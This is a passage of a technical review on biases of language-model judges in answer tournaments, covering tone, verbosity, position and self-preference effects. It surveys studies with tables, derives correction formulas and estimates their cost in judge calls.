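Tripathi and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from several models. They had the answer the judge had rejected rewritten, with instructions to keep every fact and mistake. In pairwise comparisons, a more assertive tone changed the verdict in 25.5% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the judge. The stronger judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to tone, which overturned 6% to 12% of their correct verdicts.

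*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests how judges respond to phrases that express certainty or doubt, both in single answers and in pairs. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarizes the finding as judges penalizing answers that express uncertainty.

When all the candidates come from one model, penalizing hedging isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model hedges more when it is wrong, the penalty helps the judge pick correct answers. If the model hedges no more when it is wrong, the judge eliminates answers for stating a doubt that applies equally to the others. Experiments that change only an answer's tone can show that the judge responds to tone, but not whether the hedged answers in a particular pool are more likely to be wrong.

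### Fifteen judges and a question about the Moon

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a preference for elaboration changes which answers rank highest. They built pools of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Some answers listed the statements tersely, while others added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. They assigned these styles so that elaborated answers were, on average, about as good as terse ones.

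Exactly five answers in each pool were entirely true, and the task was to find them. Each of the fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders, which took 870 comparisons per pool. The researchers then fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, and a second model that added a coefficient c for elaboration and a term for position. A c of 1.78 means that the judge picks the elaborated one of two equally good answers 86% of the time, position effects aside. Recall is the share of the five true answers that rank in the top five.

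| Judge | Pools | c | Recall, ordinary fit | Recall, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

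Five cheap judges, including the first three in the table, were competent but strongly biased, and the correction raised their recall by 0.20 to 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few pools for the test to detect an effect. Comparing each pair in both orders and taking the majority did not help these judges, because the more elaborate answer wins in either position. The frontier judges found all five correct answers without any correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which was slightly biased towards terse answers, the correction made the ranking worse.

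Xu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in the frontier judges they tested. There is less evidence for the frontier judges, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one pool. Perfect recall doesn't prove that a judge has no bias. Strong models can easily spot false statements about the Moon, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a c of +0.46, ranked the correct answers first. When a mistake is much harder to find, a preference of that size could decide the match.

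### Why comparisons cannot measure the bias

The value of c in the table depends on an assumption, because comparisons alone cannot determine it. Leaving out position, the corrected model is

log-odds(i beats j) = (q_i − q_j) + c(x_i − x_j)

where q_i is the quality of answer i, and x_i is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse. Now add 1 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract 1 from c. The two changes cancel in every pair, so the model fits the verdicts equally well whether elaborated answers are better or merely overrated.

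Adding each answer's length to the regression cannot separate quality from bias, as Xing's result already implies. Each candidate has its own unknown quality and one fixed length, so the quality terms can absorb any effect of length.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this with real verdicts. They moved c away from its estimated value, refitted the qualities and checked whether the model fit the verdicts worse. In all 48 pools, the fit was exactly as good as before. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about c.

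The published c comes from a prior, an assumption about likely values that the model uses before it sees any verdicts. This prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration. If a_i = q_i + cx_i is the total appeal of answer i, which the comparisons do reveal, the estimate is

ĉ = λN·Cov(a, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set the strength of the prior on quality and on c. Apart from some shrinkage towards zero, the model attributes to bias whatever part of the total appeal rises with elaboration. In the Moon pools this is reasonable because the researchers had made quality and elaboration nearly independent. In an ordinary pool, longer answers may really be better, and the same correction would then penalize them for it.

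### What a length correction assumes

The best-known length correction comes from a leaderboard. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model on the same prompts, and models could raise their win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the verdicts:

log-odds(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + c·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

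The first term compares the general strength of model m and baseline b. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt x, which can affect the two models differently. Setting Δ to zero and averaging m's predicted chance of winning over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often m would win if the answers were equally long.

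This regression can estimate c because each model answers many prompts at different lengths but has only one general strength. The correction treats the effect of length as bias, so if a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, it removes some real quality. In a tournament on one question, each candidate has its own quality and a single length, so the regression cannot estimate c without a further assumption.

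How well a correction works depends on whether length is a sign of quality in the data. In simulations, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose. The correction did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the size of the pool. It also lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43 on a set of machine-written summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher.

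The opposite happened on part of LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, people preferred the longer answer only 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini picked it 40% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the model's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, the correction made almost no difference. The researchers had used the human labels to fit the correction, so they could measure how much of the preference for length was a mistake.

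When few labels are available, Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but the trials covered only 60 pools, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 trusted verdicts, useful corrections passed only 59% of the time. Those verdicts cost about ten times as much as having a cheap judge evaluate one pool, but developers can reuse the result for similar questions.

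Another solution is to write a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so quality cancels when the judge compares them, and their matches measure c directly. With this design, the comparisons did contain information about c, and larger pools contained more. A developer could use such pairs to test a judge before a tournament. The method still assumes that the extra text adds nothing of value, which is true of empty clauses but may not be true of a real explanation.

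### Does comparing answers strengthen surface preferences?

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that seeing two answers together draws a judge's attention to superficial differences. They had the same models both score answers separately and compare them in pairs, on MT-Bench and on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

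| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did better on ordinary answers but worse on adversarial pairs, where the weaker answer had a misleading appeal. The loss on adversarial pairs was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so stronger judges may largely avoid the problem. Candidates sampled from one model are probably closer to the ordinary answers because nobody designed the wrong ones to look good, though in a large pool some may look good by chance.

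Tripathi and colleagues report a larger gap. When they rewrote the rejected answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, pairwise verdicts changed in about 35% of cases, while the ranking by separate scores changed in only 9%. The separate scores may be more stable partly because they rarely differ. On pairs that followed the formatting rules equally well, they tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. A tie is the right verdict on those pairs, but Landesberg's GPT-5 scores also tied on many pairs where one answer was better.

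When two answers are equally good, choosing the more confident one does the user little harm. The choice between pairwise comparison and separate scoring matters when the worse answer has the more appealing surface trait, such as confidence. In the experiment with assertive answers that broke the formatting rules, separate scores still identified the better answer, while pairwise comparisons became less accurate.

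Whether a judge does better comparing answers or scoring them separately also depends on how strong the judge is. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both methods on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy with comparisons and 88.0% with separate scores. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%. None of these three studies tested a model from 2026, so they don't show how much comparison strengthens surface preferences in current frontier judges.

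Averaging a judge's possible scores can also make separate scoring less coarse. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one, and Wang and colleagues weighted the average by these probabilities instead of using the most likely score. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

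Jeong and colleagues looked for the cause of the pairwise errors by asking judges to list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. They read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each answer separately and then compare the two with both analyses in view. In a tournament, the judge writes each analysis only once, so a pool of eight answers requires eight extra calls however many matches follow. On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it scored each answer separately, but raised GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, and GPT-4o's stayed almost the same.

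## What does the order of presentation do to a tournament?

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer occupies a particular slot in the prompt, either first or second. A candidate's length, formatting and tone stay the same in every match, but its position can change. Position bias can therefore help the same candidate round after round only if the procedure keeps putting that candidate in the same slot.

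This also makes position bias easier to measure than a preference for length. In the model that Xu, Zeng and colleagues use, the verdict depends on each answer's total appeal a_i and on a constant κ for the first slot:

log-odds(first answer wins) = a_first − a_second + κ

Swapping the two answers reverses the difference in appeal but leaves the position bias κ unchanged, so comparisons in both orders can be used to estimate κ, though not the length coefficient c. In the pools of answers about the Moon, κ was +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the first of two equally appealing answers would win 81% of the time. For DeepSeek-chat, κ was −2.40, so the first answer would win 8% of the time.

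### How often order decides a verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test on the kind of pair that a tournament compares. They sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each question and showed the two similar answers to three judges, all of which had a strong position bias.

The most detailed study is by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias* shares the first part of its title with Soumik's paper. They tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations, using MT-Bench and a set of software development tasks called DevBench. They used three measures:

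- Repetition stability is the average share of identical, repeated queries that return the judge's most common verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second. Zero means no overall leaning.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest consistency, 0.82, and fairness close to zero. Order still changed the verdict in 18% of pairs, but the changes favored each slot about equally. Gemini 1.5 Flash always gave the same verdict on the same prompt, but its consistency was only 0.67, so repeating a query in the same order would not have exposed its bias. The judges in this study are now old. Their leanings also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fairness was 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on DevBench,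 where it leaned towards the second answer.

Shi and colleagues found that consistency was lowest when the two models being compared were of similar quality. They measured similarity by how close a model's win rate was to 50%, counting each inconsistent verdict as half a win. Part of the result comes from this method, because many inconsistent verdicts pull the win rate towards 50%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports the finding with a different measure. It reports that pairs close together in a ranking account for most of a judge's inconsistency.

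Candidates from one model are often close in quality. Presentation order does the most damage when a correct and an incorrect answer look equally good to the judge, because the order can then decide which one advances.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when rerun on the same prompts. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

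On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, the median judge reversed 17% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini reversed 38%, up from 13% on MT-Bench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark.

Some reversals are only noise, and repeating the query in the same order can reveal them. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ran this check on models that judge edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, but only 10.5% when the same prompt was repeated.

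### The favored slot changes

Guan and Du recorded how often their judges preferred the first answer before any correction for order. A rate of 0.5 means the judge favored neither position overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged the other two sets of solutions.

| Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro solutions | GPT-5.2 solutions | Qwen3-8B solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
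| AIME (mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Chess, legal moves | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Chess, best moves | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

GPT-5-mini preferred the first answer in 32% to 36% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's solutions. On problems from HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it preferred the first answer 35% of the time when judging GPT-5.2's solutions and 68% of the time when judging Qwen3-8B's. The judge and the problems were the same, so the reversal must come from the solutions.

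Claude Haiku 4.5 is just as hard to predict. It was almost neutral in the Moon pools, with a κ of +0.05. On machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them, and the first summary in both orders for one. A developer therefore can't assume that a leaning measured on one set of answers will hold for another.

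### What a fixed slot does to the result

Suppose that in 30% of pairs, a judge chooses the second answer because of its position. In the other 70%, it picks the correct answer 85% of the time, whatever the order. This judge would prefer the first answer in about 35% of comparisons, close to the rates for GPT-5.2's solutions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising, also suggests that the 30% share is realistic, since eight judges had an average error rate of 31.4% when the order changed.

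If the procedure draws the order at random for each match, a correct answer beats an incorrect one with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 74.5%

Now suppose the tournament keeps a reigning winner, compares it with one new candidate at a time, and always places the reigning winner in the favored slot. This makes the reigning winner harder to replace, whether it is right or wrong. A correct challenger wins only when the judge ignores position and chooses correctly, which happens in 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% of matches. A wrong reigning winner therefore survives a correct challenger 40.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% in random order. A correct reigning winner gets the same 15-point increase and survives a wrong challenger 89.5% of the time.

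An ordinary knockout has a similar problem if the program always shows the earlier-listed candidate first. With eight candidates, the last one on the list is then shown second in every round. If only one answer is correct, it wins all three matches 72% of the time when it is last on the list, but 21% of the time when it is first. The average over all eight places is 41%, the same as with random order, so a fixed order does no harm on average when the list is random. It does harm when the list follows some pattern, for example if the program groups candidates by the model that wrote them and puts the better model's answers first.

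Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, show how strong this effect can be in a round-robin. Three judges compared up to four answers per prompt, drawn from several models. Each judge saw each pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so when a prompt had four answers, a judge without position bias would have selected each position about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the last answer for 44.6% of these prompts, and Nemotron-3-Nano selected the first for 67.5%.

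For 37.8% of prompts, Nemotron's round-robin picked an answer that GPT-4 had rated best, barely more than the 35.7% expected from a random pick. When the same judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the figure was 53.7%. The researchers attribute at least part of the tournaments' poor results to slot bias and the unbalanced schedule. The extra comparisons in a round-robin could not correct the bias because the first-listed answer had the same advantage in all its matches.

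The same problem can arise when a judge reads all the candidates at once. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that selects solutions to visual puzzles by running the judge three times. The system keeps the candidates in the same order each time, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Asking in both orders

The standard remedy is to call the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judges, describes the usual rule of declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagree. A knockout needs a winner, so Guan and Du break the tie at random.

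Judging each pair in both orders and tossing a coin when the verdicts disagree removes the slot's advantage, but in the example it is no more accurate than a single call in random order. In the 30% of pairs where the judge follows position, the two verdicts always disagree, and the coin toss is right half the time. In the other 70%, the verdicts agree and are right 85% of the time. Overall accuracy is again 74.5%.

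The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second. One call in random order is right with probability (p₁ + p₂)/2. Two calls with a coin toss on disagreement are right with probability

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = (p₁ + p₂)/2

The formula assumes the two calls are independent, but the result also holds when they are not, because each verdict in effect counts for half of the decision.

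The second call shows which verdicts depend on the order, so a developer can examine those pairs more carefully instead of picking a winner at random. If the closer look is right 70% of the time on these pairs, accuracy in the example rises from 74.5% to 80.5%. A lone correct answer among eight would then win a knockout 52% of the time instead of 41%. The gain disappears if the closer look is no better than chance.

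*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between the two orders in this way. Its method for pairs has a separate step in which the judge solves the question, then compares both answers with its own solution. When the comparison of orders points to a new winner, the method overrides the original verdict only if this step confirms that winner. The step depends on the judge's ability to solve the question, so it may help least on the hardest questions.

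When several verdicts decide a match, it can also be better to count an order-dependent verdict as an abstention than to replace it with a coin toss. Suppose five criteria each behave like the judge in the example, with independent errors. The majority is right 89% of the time if every disagreement between orders becomes a random vote, and 93% of the time if those criteria abstain and a coin settles only tied matches. The real gain is probably smaller because criteria that share a judge model often make the same mistakes. In a round-robin, the equivalent is to give each candidate half a point when the orders disagree.

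Graded verdicts can recover some of the information that a coin toss discards. Gondara and colleagues let the judge call an answer much better or slightly better, and scored the verdict from +2 for a strong preference for the first slot to −2 for a strong preference for the second. If q is the judge's preference for a particular candidate and b is its preference for the first slot, then

v₁ = q + b with the candidate first, and v₂ = −q + b with the candidate second

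Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. Suppose the judge calls the candidate much better when it comes first, but calls the other answer only slightly better when the order is reversed. The winner changes with the order, but q is +0.5, so the judge still leans towards the candidate. Sandan and colleagues similarly average each answer's marks over both orders.

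How much it helps to remove slot bias depends on the judge. In a test with 500 pairs per judge, the correlation between q and the difference in GPT-4's ratings was 0.44 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 0.10 for Nemotron. Nemotron's judgments contained little information about quality even after its slot bias was removed.

*PsychePass* (2026), which runs tournaments between therapy dialogues, reports that swapping the order of the dialogues did not remove enough of the order bias in pilot experiments. It therefore divides both dialogues into stages and alternates them: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, then A's second. This works when both texts have matching stages, but it may not suit solutions to a mathematics problem, which can take entirely different routes.

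### What the extra calls cost

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, to 14 for a knockout of eight answers and 56 for a round-robin. The two calls for a match can run at the same time, so the tournament doesn't have to take longer. In the example, examining the flagged pairs more closely would add about two calls to the knockout, although each might be longer than an ordinary comparison.

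Guan and Du use five criteria, so their knockout takes 70 calls. They estimate that it needs up to about four times as much input text as using the same criteria to approve or reject each solution separately. The input doubles because each call includes two solutions, and doubles again because each pair is judged in both orders.

Drawing the order at random takes no extra judge calls, and it is the better choice if a coin toss would settle every disagreement between the two orders anyway. A round-robin can also balance how often each candidate comes first without extra calls. With eight candidates, each plays seven matches and can come first in three or four of them. Asking in both orders is worth the extra calls when the procedure uses the disagreements, or when the developer doesn't yet know how strongly the order affects the judge.

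## Does a judge favour answers written like its own?

Like its length, a candidate's author stays the same in every match, so a judge that prefers answers from its own model can favor them in every round. The usual name for this is *self-preference*, and it covers three different effects:

- Authorship: the judge recognizes an answer as its own, or the prompt says that it is, and the judge favors it for that reason.
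- Familiarity: the judge favors wording that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it.
- Shared mistakes: the judge makes the same error as the answer and therefore accepts it.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, found that judges that were better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model's own text is also more predictable to it, and that could be the cause instead. Also in 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated predictable text more highly than people did.

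### Which effects cancel

The three effects can all be part of the bias b in a judge that responds to q + b. For candidate i,

b_i = A·o_i + F·f_i + m_i

where o_i is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the candidate and 0 if it didn't, f_i measures how predictable the judge finds the wording, and m_i is the undeserved credit for a mistake that the judge misses. A and F set the strength of the first two effects.

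If every candidate comes from the judge's own model, o_i is always 1, so the authorship bonus cancels in every match, however large A is. It also cancels if no candidate comes from the judge's model. The effects of familiarity and shared mistakes don't cancel, because answers from one model still differ in their wording and errors.

When a pool contains answers from several models, a judge's preference for its own model's answers can decide the winner. Suppose a judge picks a correct answer over an incorrect one in 80% of matches when authorship plays no role, and picks its own model's answer over an equally good one from another model 60% of the time. This preference multiplies the odds that its own model's answer wins a match by 1.5. The table shows what happens to a lone correct answer in a knockout of eight.

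| Author of the correct answer | Author of the wrong answers | Chance of winning one match | Chance of winning all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's model | Judge's model | 80% | 51% |
| Judge's model | Another model | 86% | 63% |
| Another model | Judge's model | 73% | 38% |

The last row matters most, because developers add a second model to a pool so that it can solve questions the first one can't.

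A model tends to generate text it assigns high probability. If the same model is also the judge and favours predictable wording, it would lean towards the pool's typical answers. Like a majority vote, this bias helps when the typical answer is right and does harm when that answer is wrong.

### The bias in mixed pools

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. This keeps quality fixed, because only the judge changes.

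All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5, 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, while the other judges' rankings imply a figure of roughly half. Claude Opus 5 placed its own above 99.4%, but the other judges also usually ranked them at or near the top. A judge's win rate for its own answers is therefore a poor measure of its bias.

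These judges ranked whole lists, so the effect sizes may not apply to pairwise matches. The doctors' review was also incomplete, so the study shows that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but not which of them is right.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise judges from four older open model families. The answers from a judge's own family always came from a different model, such as a larger one. A simple comparison of how much each judge favoured its own family made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, Qwen's and Yi's answers each gained 7.6 points from a judge of their own family, while Gemma's gained 8.4 and Llama's 3.4. A judge from the same family as one of the candidate models is therefore not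 neutral, even if it is a different model.

Some judges, however, favor other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as almost equal. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer whichever came first, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, 23 points below its baseline.

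Some of these differences may come from the matching. For example, if GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude may be right to prefer the alternatives. Still, the range is so wide that a developer can't assume the direction or size of a judge's bias. Stronger models were not reliably fairer in this study. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the more biased judges were asked to choose on five separate criteria and the majority choice was taken, much as Guan and Du do.

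### Recognition or familiar wording?

When Ansari and colleagues told judges who had written each answer on 200 of the medical questions, the judges' bias toward their own answers fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias should have grown if judges favoured their own answers because they knew who had written them. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent self-preference.

An explicit authorship label can still affect a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the selections one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded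 two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections with the first label scored about 4.9 on average and those with the second about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. The medical study may have had a different result because it used model names, which a judge may not connect with itself. In a tournament, such a label does no harm if every candidate has it, but it can decide a match if only one does. This could happen if a prompt asks the judge to compare its own draft with an alternative.

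Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability each judge assigned to the words of an answer. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. The result fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because an answer can also be predictable to a judge for reasons that make it better. An experiment could settle this only by changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

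The same analysis suggests roughly how much familiarity could matter when all the answers come from one model. An answer whose lead in predictability was one standard deviation above average had about 15% better odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an even match from 50% to 54%. With this advantage in all three rounds of a knockout between equally good candidates, an answer would win the tournament about 15% of the time instead of 12.5%. The real effect may be smaller, because answers from one model probably differ less than answers from different model families.

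### When the judge makes the same mistake

Shared mistakes are easiest to study on questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions about mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the subject. They also chose their own answers more often, but usually because those answers were right. The table gives results on the mathematics problems for pairs where exactly one answer was correct. The last two columns show how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

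| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own answer right when chosen | Chose own wrong answer | Same, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.8% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.6% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.4% | 97.3% | 86.2% | – |

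Qwen2.5 72B was the most accurate judge, but it was also the most likely to choose its own wrong answer over an opponent's correct one. This was possible because it rarely gave a wrong answer when its opponent was right. When it did, it chose its own answer 86.2% of the time, averaged over seven opponents. The rate was exactly 100% against five of them and 53.3% against GPT-4o. With so few cases, the exact figure is uncertain, but across the eleven judges, stronger models generally chose their own wrong answers more often.

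A judge may support its own wrong answers because the questions are hard, rather than because it favours itself. A strong model mostly fails on hard questions, where it would also struggle to judge another model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours itself, it should support its own wrong answer more than the substitute.

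The difference was usually small. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers slightly less support than it gave those of other models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more support, but there were only 20 of them to test. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 news summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

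The control shows that authorship is a minor cause of these errors, but a wrong answer does as much harm when it wins because the judge missed the mistake as when it wins because the judge wrote it. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, and would have given another model's about 34%. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, so a judge seems to accept its own mistake from other models too.

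When the judge's own model generated the candidates, many of them may contain the same mistake the judge would make. The judge may then choose a correct answer over one of these less than half the time, in which case more rounds or repeated calls make the result worse.

Letting the judge reason before deciding helped all five models that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this way. The improvement was greater in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent benefits, and reasoning sometimes increased the extra support that a judge gave its own wrong answers, especially with Qwen models. Both results can be true because reasoning can make a judge less likely to accept wrong answers in general without removing its preference for its own. When all the answers come from one model, the general improvement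 matters more.

### A preference for the stronger model

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a related bias in judges that compared worked solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from eight models of different ability, and the judge had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. The paper looked closely at pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong.

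A judge's accuracy on these pairs depended strongly on which model wrote the correct solution. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy was sometimes almost 100% when the generally stronger model was correct, but often below 20% when the weaker one was. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the wording.

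Shared mistakes may also explain part of this. If a strong model gets a problem wrong, the judge may well get it wrong too, and it will then reject the weaker model's correct solution regardless of its style. The study doesn't separate these causes.

A judge's preference for answers written like its own is often useful when the judge is the stronger model, because that model is right more often. The preference disappears when one model wrote all the candidates. In a mixed pool, it works against the correct answer on questions that only the weaker model solved.

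### The same model or another family?

When all the candidates come from one model, the simplest choice is to let that model judge them. The developer needs only one model, the judge's preference for its own writing applies equally to every candidate, and a model that is good at solving the problems is usually good at judging answers to them. Some tournaments judged this way have improved accuracy. The main argument for using a judge from another family is that it may make different mistakes. This advantage is limited, because model families share some errors, and a judge that can't solve the problems will add errors of its own.

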